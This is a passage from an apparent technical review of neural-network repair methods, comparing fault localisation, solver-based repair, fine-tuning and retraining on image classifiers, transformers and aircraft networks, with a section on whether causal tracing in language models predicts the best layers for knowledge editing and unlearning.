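| Selection | Weights changed | Repair rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 472 | 74.7% | 1.5% |
| Random | 472 | 8.3% | 0.2% |
| Arachne | 11 on average | 17.1% | 0.2% |
| Random | 11 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

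RepTran had the highest repair rate in all 18 tasks. Arachne's 11 weights also repaired about twice as many failures as 472 random ones.

An average RepTran repair corrected about 15 of the 20 targeted test images and broke about 134 others. A repair with 472 random weights corrected between one and two on average and broke about 15. Both broke nine or ten images for each one they corrected, while Arachne broke about four. These ratios are rough because they are calculated from rounded published break rates, and the first few failures are presumably the easiest to correct. Even so, RepTran's score seems to have selected weights that strongly affect the network's predictions in general, not only the wrong ones.

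### Different weights, similar repairs

RepTran changed about 40 times as many weights as Arachne, so the gap between their repair rates doesn't show which score is better. Ishimoto and colleagues therefore ran the variant of Arachne that can select any number of weights. They combined the repair rate R and the share K of positive inputs that stayed correct into a harmonic mean, 2RK/(R + K), which is high only if both are high. The results on CIFAR-100 were:

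| Weights changed | RepTran | Arachne variant | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 236 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 472 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 944 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.25 |

With 236 or more weights, the two scores performed almost alike, and both did far better than random selection, so most of Arachne's disadvantage came from changing too few weights. RepTran's repair rate was significantly higher than the variant's in only one of eight comparisons (two datasets, four list lengths), the one with 11 weights on CIFAR-100. Each comparison covered only nine tasks, which may be too few to detect a modest difference. The harmonic mean also changes little when breakage rises. At a repair rate of 90%, raising the break rate from 1% to 5% lowers the mean only from 0.94 to 0.92, but would break about 365 more CIFAR-100 test images.

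The two scores gave these similar results with largely different weights. Ishimoto and colleagues measured the overlap with the Jaccard coefficient, the number of weights on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. The median was 0.13, and the range was 0 to 0.47. Two lists of 472 weights with a coefficient of 0.13 share about 109 weights.

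That overlap is less than a quarter of each list, but far more than expected by chance. Two lists of 472 weights drawn at random from the block's 4.7 million would usually share none. Some overlap is expected because RepTran's score includes Arachne's two measures. The shared weights might account for most of the repair effect. Repairing only those weights could test this.

Changing the balance between forward impact and gradient loss in RepTran's score also had no detectable effect on repair or break rates. Reducing the neuron score to MisAct, the average activity on failures, did not significantly change repair rates. Reducing it to VDiff, the comparison of failures with correct inputs, significantly lowered the repair rate on Tiny-ImageNet, the other image collection. VDiff, the part of the score that looks most like a diagnosis, therefore contributed less than MisAct.

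### Leverage is not the same as cause

These results suggest that localisation finds weights that an optimiser can adjust to change the wrong outputs, which is a weaker achievement than finding where the fault originated. If each failure had a unique cause in a few weights, two lists of weights with little in common should not both lead to good repairs.

Suppose a network computes y = a · b · x, with weights a = 2 and b = 1. When x is 1, it outputs 2 but should output 6. Raising a to 6 or b to 3 would repair it. The gradient of the output is 1 with respect to a and 2 with respect to b, so a gradient score would identify b as the faulty weight.

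Someone could have produced this network by damaging different working networks. If the original weights were a = 2 and b = 3, then b is at fault, but if they were a = 6 and b = 1, then a is at fault. The repair works in both cases. But because the damaged network is the same in both, any score computed from its weights and behaviour must give the same answer, which will be wrong in one of them.

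For many repairs, it is largely enough to find weights that strongly affect the network's output. A developer who wants a classifier to stop confusing two classes does not need to know how the confusion arose, and the last-layer repairs described earlier correct many failures without any diagnosis. But a good repair needs weights that affect the failures much more than they affect positive inputs, and RepTran's break rate shows that a score can find influential weights that are not selective in this way. Changing influential weights may also be insufficient when the aim is to remove information, since a change to one part of a network can suppress an answer while another part still stores it.

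### Where a fact is traced and where to edit it

Researchers have tested whether the place where a language model appears to store a fact is also the best place to change it. ROME's developers used causal tracing to justify editing the middle layers. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked this justification on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at nine of the model's 28 layers, then used ROME to make a separate edit at each of those layers.

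They scored an edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

If tracing showed where to edit, rewrite scores should be higher at layers with stronger tracing effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of which layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores on its own, while the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%, only 0.1 percentage points more than the choice of layer alone.

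ROME's average score in this experiment was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and several other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening a correct answer. Across these conditions, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. This left much more to explain, but adding tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points.

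The relationship was strongest in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which fine-tuning had to make the model give the correct answer despite noise in the subject's representation. Even there, tracing added only about three points, and always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override information from others, because a transformer builds up its answer gradually across layers. They also argue that finding where a model's internal states carry a fact, which is the purpose of tracing, is a different problem from finding where a change would be most effective. Tracing may still be useful for other choices, since it drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME's edits work better on average than at other tokens. The study covered only two models and simple factual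 statements in English, so results could differ for larger models or other kinds of behaviour.

### Later tests and replies

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) show that the strength of the optimiser can decide the outcome. They tried to make Alpaca-7B, a small language model, answer questions more truthfully by changing the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, the units that combine information from different words. These heads were chosen because a simple classifier could distinguish true from false answers by their activity.

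The first test used a simple edit that adds a fixed direction to each head's output. It worked much better on the selected heads than on 16 random sets of the same size. The second test optimised the edit by training a small adapter restricted to the chosen heads. With this stronger method, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as adapting all the heads. Of 24 heads tested one at a time, five were each about as effective as adapting the whole set, although the classifier had ranked none of the five highly.

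The first result may reflect a less accurate edit for the random heads rather than a benefit from localisation, because the simple edit and the selection relied on the same activity data. Similarly, the SHARPEN and RepTran controls show that localisation helps a search with a limited number of trials, but a stronger optimiser might find good repairs in the random weights too.

Work on unlearning suggests something similar. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) ran controlled tests of methods that restrict unlearning to selected parameters and found that effective unlearning does not depend on changing one particular set of parameters.

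The traced location can also vary with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three different prompts, and the strongest effect appeared at layers 12, 16 and 20. *Moir* (2026) still uses tracing to choose editing layers in six models, including two versions of Qwen3. The traced effect peaked at layer 8 in the base version and at layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a location found before fine-tuning may be out of date afterwards. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) accepts the criticism of tracing and instead uses gradients for the old and new answers to choose layers.

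Some results are more favourable to tracing. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models, LLaDA and Dream, that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was only 0.33 in Dream, because edits worked well across a much wider range of layers. These correlations compare layers as a whole, so they don't show that tracing can pick the best layer for an individual fact.

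*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared traced layers with the last three layers of Gemma3, a model that accepts images and text. The traced layers scored higher on four of five measures. Three of the gains were below half a point, and the fourth, on a measure of generalisation, was from 70.9 to 75.0. The comparison shows that the last three layers were a poor default, but it did not include random layers or a fixed choice of middle layers.

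The results may differ partly because the tests target different types of behaviour. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) contrasts factual knowledge, which depends mainly on feed-forward layers, with skills such as continuing a repeated pattern, which depend mainly on attention. It argues that the feed-forward components stay in place during further training, so localisation should remain useful for longer when the target is a fact.

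Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that researchers have been looking for the wrong components. Tracing favours components that strongly affect the output, including some that merely extract a fact the model has already retrieved. If an edit changes only those, another prompt may extract the fact by a different route. Guo and colleagues therefore target the earlier layers that look the fact up, and they found that the robustness of edits and unlearning differed sharply depending on how they had located the components. Identifying the lookup layers took manual analysis of how the model recalls particular kinds of fact, so the approach is harder to apply to an unfamiliar failure.

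### Scoring a diagnosis directly

All these tests judge localisation by what happens after a change, because trained weights contain no record of a true fault to check a diagnosis against. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using another localisation method as the reference would be circular, because it would measure only whether the two methods agree.

Faults in training programs are easier to check because developers record how they fixed them, but the recorded fix may not be the only correct one. In *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested four tools on programs with known faults, such as a wrong learning rate. Measured against the recorded fix, the best tool found an average of 31% of the faults. The researchers then searched for other changes that improved the trained network at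 least as much, and counting those as correct too raised the best average to 61%. A network can have millions of weights, while a training program has a few dozen settings, so there are probably many more equivalent ways to repair the weights.

The remaining option is to choose in advance which weights store the information. Boglioni and colleagues trained language models with one and seven billion parameters on personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details change only its own random 5% of the eligible weights. They then used unlearning methods to remove some people's details, and checked whether the methods had changed the weights that stored those details.

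Weights are ranked by how the method changed them, and the precision score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the planted set ranks above one from outside it. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. When the one-billion-parameter model had to forget email addresses, the highest-scoring ordinary method was SimNPO, which uses no localisation. It suppressed the addresses well but scored only 0.515. The two methods that use localisation, AlphaEdit and MemFlex, scored no higher.

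Boglioni and colleagues also tested an "oracle" method, which was given the location of the weights that held the information and changed only those. It scored 0.915. They then fine-tuned each model on other personal data to see whether the forgotten email addresses would resurface, and the oracle's model leaked the fewest addresses. This is the best evidence that the true location can matter, at least when the aim is to erase something. For phone and licence numbers, however, SimNPO resisted the attack equally well. The oracle also used a different training objective from the other methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of location. A stricter control would apply the oracle's objective to the same number of randomly chosen weights.

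*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) tests more directly whether knowing the location is enough. In its controlled experiment, localisation accurately identified where the researchers had planted the information, but this did not predict which weights were better to change. The best choice also depended on the unlearning objective and the type of personal information. The study therefore tries out several candidate sets of weights of equal size instead of choosing between them by localisation alone.

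## The three paradigms compared on the same faults

Few experiments test methods from different paradigms on the same network and the same faults. In every comparison below, the researchers tested at least one method of their own and also chose the faults, settings and measures. Independent tests would be stronger evidence, and benchmarking platforms such as AIREPAIR, which Sun and colleagues cite, make them easier to run. Papers also use "retraining" and "fine-tuning" in different senses, so it is important to check what each baseline did.

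### Arachne against "retraining"

Sohn and colleagues compared the first version of Arachne with what they call retraining. They used three deliberately undertrained image classifiers and targeted the three most common kinds of error in each. Every repair set contained five failures of one kind and 200 positive inputs, and each method ran 30 times. Arachne searched for new values for about five weights in the last layer. The retraining baseline ran gradient descent on the same 205 inputs, for 20 passes on Fashion-MNIST and five on the other two datasets.

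The baseline never used the rest of the training data, so it counts here as fine-tuning by gradient descent with a small amount of replay. Sohn and colleagues call this baseline "too simplistic". They left out methods such as MODE because those need extra data and Arachne does not.

The second most common error on CIFAR-10 was mistaking birds for deer. A run counted as a success if it corrected at least one of the five failures and broke none of the 200 positive inputs:

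| Method | Failures repaired | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Arachne | 44% | 80% |
| Gradient descent on 205 inputs | 75% | 20% |

Gradient descent usually repaired more failures than Arachne, although on the second most common traffic-sign error it corrected 10% and Arachne corrected 52%. It also usually broke something, but its average break rate was only about 1%, or two of the 200 images. The strict definition of success therefore turns a small difference in breakage into a large difference in success rate.

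These rates describe only the repair set. Sohn and colleagues also counted changes on 10,000 unseen images after repairing the most common CIFAR-10 error, which was mistaking cats for dogs:

| Unseen images | Arachne | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Cats corrected | 90 | 200 |
| All images corrected | 106 | 549 |
| All images broken | 98 | 452 |
| Broken images of neither cats nor dogs | 41 | 356 |

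Gradient descent corrected twice as many cats as Arachne and raised overall accuracy by about one percentage point, while Arachne left accuracy almost unchanged. But gradient descent also made the network misclassify hundreds of images it had previously got right and that were unrelated to the fault, such as cars and horses. Accuracy rose partly because the network was undertrained. It was right on only 70% of the test images, so almost any further training was likely to help. Sohn and colleagues also stopped gradient descent when test accuracy began to fall, which slightly inflates its test results.

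The later version of *Arachne* compares its method with Apricot, a retraining method. Arachne corrected an average of 61.3% of unseen failures, compared with 10.2% for Apricot, which took tens of times as long. However, Apricot is designed to raise overall accuracy, and this test does not measure that.

### NeuRecover against training from scratch

Tokui and colleagues used a stronger baseline. They trained a new network from scratch on the original training data, together with the failures and some positive inputs from a separate repair set. Training lasted ten passes, as it had for the original network. They compared the result with NeuRecover, which changes only weights that its diagnosis selects, on nine combinations of network and dataset. Three of the nine show the range:

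| Network and data | NeuRecover: repair rate | NeuRecover: break rate | Retraining: repair rate | Retraining: break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-layer network, traffic signs | 13.4% | 1.7% | 45.7% | 1.1% |
| 8-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.0% | 38.1% | 11.1% |
| VGG16, Fashion-MNIST | 15.1% | 1.3% | 30.8% | 2.0% |

Retraining had a higher repair rate than NeuRecover in all nine cases and a lower break rate in three. It raised overall accuracy in all nine, by 0.5 to 2.8 points, while NeuRecover raised it in only two. Retraining was therefore clearly better when it did not matter which errors were corrected.

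The result changed when Tokui and colleagues targeted one kind of error. They chose cats mistaken for dogs in CIFAR-10 and shirts mistaken for T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, with three network designs for each. Averaging their six results gives:

| Method | Targeted failures repaired | Positive inputs broken |
|---|---|---|
| NeuRecover | 5.9% | 0.9% |
| Retraining | 18.3% | 5.7% |
| Arachne | 36.5% | 8.9% |

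Arachne and NeuRecover both use fault localisation, but they are at opposite ends of this table, with retraining between them. NeuRecover has a low break rate, but it repaired only about 6% of the targeted failures.

In one of the six cases, the VGG16 network for CIFAR-10 classified about 8,088 test images correctly and misclassified about 339 cats. Retraining corrected roughly 59 of those cats but made the network misclassify about 400 images it had previously classified correctly. Overall accuracy still rose by 1.2 points, so retraining must also have corrected about 460 untargeted errors. Tokui and colleagues call this a shuffling effect.

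Some of the shuffling probably comes from retraining from scratch rather than from the added failures. Retraining from scratch without them would show how much.

### One aircraft network under all three paradigms

BIRDNN includes both a retraining method and a method with fault localisation, so Liang and colleagues provide results for two paradigms from the same team, on the same ACAS Xu networks:

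| Network | BIRDNN retraining | BIRDNN with localisation |
|---|---|---|
| N₃,₃ (easy) | 1.3 s | 16.8 s |
| N₁,₉ (hard) | 174.7 s | 16.7 s |
| N₂,₉ (hard) | 87.5 s | 16.0 s |

Both methods were right on every test point. Retraining was 13 times faster than the localised search on the easy network but five to ten times slower on the hard ones. The localised search took about the same time on all three, probably because its running time depends mainly on the number of particles and rounds. Retraining continues until safety stops improving, which can take much longer on a hard network.

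PRDNN's developers also repaired N₂,₉, using their solver and two forms of gradient fine-tuning. Combining their results with those of Liang and colleagues puts all three paradigms side by side:

| Method | Unseen failures repaired | Positive inputs broken | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining (BIRDNN) | 100% | none | 87.5 s |
| Gradient fine-tuning of all weights | 96% | 11.9% | unfinished after 78 min |
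| Gradient fine-tuning of one late layer, with early stopping | 100% | under 1% | under 3 s |
| Solver (PRDNN) | 94.7% | none | 21.2 s |
| Fault localisation (BIRDNN) | 100% | none | 16.0 s |
| Fault localisation (CARE) | 99.35% | none | 197.6 s |

The two teams used different computers and test points, and may not have targeted exactly the same properties, so small differences mean little. Nearly every method repaired this network almost completely, which makes it a poor test for ranking them. Gradient descent on all weights was the clear exception, breaking about one positive input in eight. The fastest method left at least ten errors in its own repair set. Only PRDNN came with a proof, which covers ten two-dimensional slices of the input space.

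PRDNN could repair only the last layer, while BIRDNN could repair any layer by changing five neurons. These results are compatible because PRDNN's requirement was stricter and had to hold at every point on the slices, whereas a network repaired by BIRDNN only had to give acceptable answers at sampled points.

### A solver against gradient descent

PRDNN's other experiments compare it with gradient descent on larger networks. For SqueezeNet, its developers used repair sets of four sizes, drawn from the difficult photographs described earlier. They tried two settings for fine-tuning and repaired ten layers separately with PRDNN. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images:

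| Photographs | PRDNN: loss with best layer | PRDNN: time for that layer | PRDNN: time for all ten layers | Fine-tuning: loss | Fine-tuning: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.7 min | 15 min | 8.2–10.2 | 5–9 min |
| 200 | 1.1 | 2.8 min | 31 min | 9.6 | 12–27 min |
| 400 | 5.1 | 4.8 min | 67 min | 11.1–13.8 | 34–69 min |
| 752 | 5.3 | 8.5 min | 250 min | 13.4–15.4 | 82–153 min |

PRDNN's best repair did less damage than fine-tuning at every set size. It was also faster, but only for a developer who already knew which layer to repair. Trying all ten layers in turn usually took longer than fine-tuning, although running them in parallel would shorten the wait to 86 minutes for the largest set. The fine-tuning times also leave out the manual search for a good learning rate.

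The learning rate decided the outcome on foggy digits. The next table shows the results with 100 clear-to-foggy lines:

| Method | Gain on unseen foggy digits | Loss on clear digits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRDNN, second layer | 42.9 points | 2.4 points | 10 min 56 s |
| PRDNN, third layer | 46.0 points | 5.9 points | 18.4 s |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.05 | 37.7 points | 31.4 points | 3.1 s |
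| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 60.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 s |

With the lower learning rate, fine-tuning beat the third-layer repair on every measure. Compared with the second-layer repair, it gained 17 points more on foggy digits and lost only 0.8 points more on clear ones. The solver did better when data were scarce. With ten lines, its third-layer repair gained 32.1 points on foggy digits and lost 5.7 on clear ones, while the better fine-tuning setting gained 27.5 and lost 8.3.

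The higher learning rate was also unreliable. With 50 lines, fine-tuning ran for almost half an hour without reaching its target and left a network that did little better than guessing. PRDNN has no learning rate to choose. It also guarantees the right answer at every density of fog along each line, whereas fine-tuning checks only the points sampled from that line.

### RepTran against PRoViT on vision transformers

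Ishimoto and colleagues compared RepTran, which uses fault localisation, with the three variants of PRoViT, which don't. PRoViT normally changes a transformer's last layer. For this comparison, they applied it to the feed-forward network in the last block, where RepTran works, so that the methods would differ only in how they changed that network. RepTran changes a few hundred of the network's 4.7 million weights, while PRoViT may change all of them. The results don't measure how well PRoViT works on the last layer, which it was designed to change.

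The next table shows how each variant differed from RepTran, averaged over the 18 faults:

| PRoViT variant | Repair rate | Break rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | +1% | +22% | +90% |
| Fine-tuning | +10% | +20% | −84% |
| Fine-tuning, then linear program | +5% | −20% | +51% |

These are relative changes, so a 20% increase raises a break rate from 1.5% to 1.8%. The first row covers only 13 faults because the linear program exceeded its 1,800-second limit on the other five, all from Tiny-ImageNet.

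The averages hide large differences between faults. Plain fine-tuning had a lower break rate than RepTran on 10 of the 18 faults. On one Tiny-ImageNet fault, it raised the break rate from 0.8% to about 2.5%. Without that fault, its average increase in breakage falls from 20% to 9%. That fault was also the only one on which fine-tuning took longer than RepTran. On each of the other 17, it took at least 97% less time, finishing in seconds instead of minutes.

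Ishimoto and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is fast because it overfits the repair set. Their repair rates offer little support for this, since they were measured on unseen failures, and fine-tuning matched or beat RepTran on 16 of the 18 faults. Fault localisation clearly beats random selection when a search can change only a few hundred weights. But here, gradient descent could change the whole component, and it did about as well without fault localisation.

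### Why two measures of breakage disagree

Fine-tuning followed by a linear program had a lower average break rate than RepTran, but another measure seems to show the opposite. Ishimoto and colleagues counted the test images that only one method repaired or broke consistently, meaning in all five of its runs. They included the variant of Arachne that can select any number of weights. Adding up their counts over the 18 faults gives:

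| Method | Consistently repaired by this method only | Consistently broken by this method only |
|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 5 | 137 |
| Arachne variant | 5 | 81 |
| PRoViT, fine-tuning then linear program | 31 | 525 |

They attribute PRoViT's higher count to the fact that it changes the whole feed-forward network. Yet the published break rates imply that one run on all 18 faults breaks fewer images in total with this PRoViT variant (roughly 1,700) than with RepTran (roughly 2,400). The higher count covers only the images that PRoViT alone consistently breaks.

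Randomness probably explains much of this. RepTran's search can give a different repair each time, so an image may break in one run and survive the next. PRoViT's runs start from the same weights and use the same data, so they are likely to produce similar repairs. Suppose method A breaks the same 100 images in all five runs, while method B breaks 100 images chosen at random from 500 vulnerable ones in each run. The chance that B breaks a particular vulnerable image in all five runs is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so its consistent count will usually be zero.

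RepTran and the Arachne variant share two of their scores and use the same kind of search, so they may often break the same images. An image that both methods break counts for neither, which may lower their counts. The comparison includes no method similar to PRoViT that would lower its count in the same way.

For a developer who will deploy a single repaired network, the total number of broken images matters more than the number that break every time. The latter is more useful for finding inputs that a particular method puts at risk.

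### Converting break rates into images

RepTran's repair of the most common CIFAR-100 confusion, described earlier, corrected 20 test images and broke about 82. Converting the rates that Ishimoto and colleagues published for the other methods in the same way gives:

| Method | Corrected, out of 21 | Broken, out of 9,118 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepTran | 20 | 82 | 351 s |
| Arachne | 4 | 18 | 424 s |
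| PRoViT, linear program | 21 | 105 | 183 s |
| PRoViT, fine-tuning | 21 | 105 | under 2 s |
| PRoViT, fine-tuning then linear program | 21 | 95 | 190 s |

The numbers of broken images are approximate because the published rates are rounded. Each method broke between four and five images for every one it corrected, whether or not it used fault localisation. Arachne's break rate on this fault was lower because it corrected fewer images, not because it broke fewer per correction. The counts leave out other errors that a repair happens to correct, so overall accuracy may have fallen by less than they suggest.

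Damage can also accumulate over successive repairs. Sohn and colleagues used Arachne to try to correct 20 failures of a fully trained CIFAR-10 classifier, one at a time, and succeeded with 15. The classifier's accuracy on 5,000 unseen images fell from 72.3% to 70.0%, a net loss of about 115 correct answers, or nearly eight for each failure corrected.

### Backdoors, adversarial attacks and unfairness

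Sun and colleagues compared SHARPEN with a wider range of methods. For the backdoor tests, they trained image classifiers on data in which some images contained a hidden trigger. They used three kinds of trigger: a patch of pixels, a faint watermark and a slight warping of the image. They then repaired each network with 1,000 images from the test set and measured the attack's success on the rest.

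The hardest test used VGG16 with ten ImageNet classes. The table shows relative changes, averaged over the three triggers:

| Method | Fault localisation | Attack success | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARPEN | yes | −91.9% | −5.3% | 3 min |
| APRNN | no | −83.6% | −0.5% | 24 min |
| INNER | yes | −80.5% | −5.1% | 10 min |
| IR | yes | −91.0% | −43.7% | 25 min |
| AI-Lancet | yes | −98.1% | −72.4% | 14 min |
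| CARE | yes | −0.8% | −2.2% | 11 h |

APRNN, which applies a solver to a layer without first locating the fault, did better overall than four of the five methods that use localisation. AI-Lancet removed almost the whole backdoor but also most of the network's ability to classify images. After CARE had run for 11 hours, the attack still worked almost as well as before.

Sun and colleagues rank the methods by a score that subtracts the change in attack success from the change in accuracy. SHARPEN scores 86.6 on this network and APRNN 83.1. The score gives a 1% loss of accuracy the same weight as a 1% smaller reduction in attack success, which may not match a developer's priorities. With the patch trigger, SHARPEN lowered accuracy by 11.3% and APRNN by 0.1%, so a developer who needs to preserve accuracy might prefer APRNN. SHARPEN also had the advantage of a clean network to guide its localisation.

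The ranking changed on the other two networks. On VGG13, APRNN again came second with a score of 93.2, but CARE was close behind with 92.2. On ResNet18, which classifies traffic signs, CARE scored 90.1 and APRNN only 77.8, because APRNN lowered accuracy by about 30% with two of the triggers. INNER came second there with 94.0, but one of the figures behind this must be wrong, because the reported 19.9% rise in accuracy from 86.9% would take it above 100%.

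In the adversarial tests, Sun and colleagues altered images slightly to make two networks choose a particular wrong class. SHARPEN had the highest average score at 96.9, CARE came second with 91.1, and APRNN scored 65.4. APRNN's score was low mainly because it reduced ResNet18's accuracy by 34%.

These tests also included PIAT, the closest method to retraining because it is a form of adversarial training. It reduced attack success by 82% on VGG13 and 73% on ResNet18, with accuracy losses of 0% and 3.2%. The repair and test images all came from attacks that had already succeeded. The tests may therefore understate PIAT's value, because adversarial training also aims to resist new attacks that an attacker might find by studying the repaired network.

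The fairness tests compared SHARPEN with IDNN, CARE, PRDNN and ADF, which retrains a network on generated examples of discrimination. SHARPEN had the highest average score, 76.2, followed by IDNN with 64.4. CARE, PRDNN and ADF all scored below 42, even though CARE uses fault localisation, as SHARPEN and IDNN do. Across all three kinds of fault, results often differed more between methods in the same paradigm than between paradigms.

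### Weights, data, time, guarantees and damage

The table below summarises the paradigms, with gradient descent and solvers in separate columns because their guarantees differ. The figures come from different networks, faults and computers, so they do not show how the methods would rank on a new problem.

| | Retraining | Fine-tuning by gradient descent | Fine-tuning with a solver | Fine-tuning with fault localisation |
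|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights changed** | All | All, or those in a chosen layer or block | Usually those in one chosen layer | From about five weights to a few hundred, or the weights of selected neurons |
| **Data** | Original data or a stand-in, plus the failures | The failures, sometimes with a few positive inputs | The failures or a region, sometimes with positive inputs to protect | The failures and a sample of positive inputs; NeuRecover needs a saved earlier copy |
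| **Time** | 1 s to 3 min for BIRDNN on ACAS Xu; 10 to 13 hours for MODE on large image classifiers | Seconds on most transformer faults; up to 2.5 hours on SqueezeNet without a graphics card | 21 s on ACAS Xu slices; 24 min on VGG16; over 30 min on some transformer faults | 16 s for BIRDNN on ACAS Xu; 5 to 13 min for RepTran; 11 hours for CARE on VGG16 |
| **Guarantee** | None, except with methods such as Veritex when they finish | None beyond the inputs checked | The stated specification, if the solver finds a repair | Usually none |
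| **Typical damage** | 1% to 13% of positive inputs broken when training from scratch | 0.3% to 7% broken on transformers; 8 to 15 points of accuracy lost on SqueezeNet | 0 to 6 points lost with PRDNN's best layer; up to 34% of accuracy lost with APRNN | 0.4% to 5.7% broken with RepTran; 0.2% to 2% with NeuRecover on targeted errors; up to 24% with Arachne |
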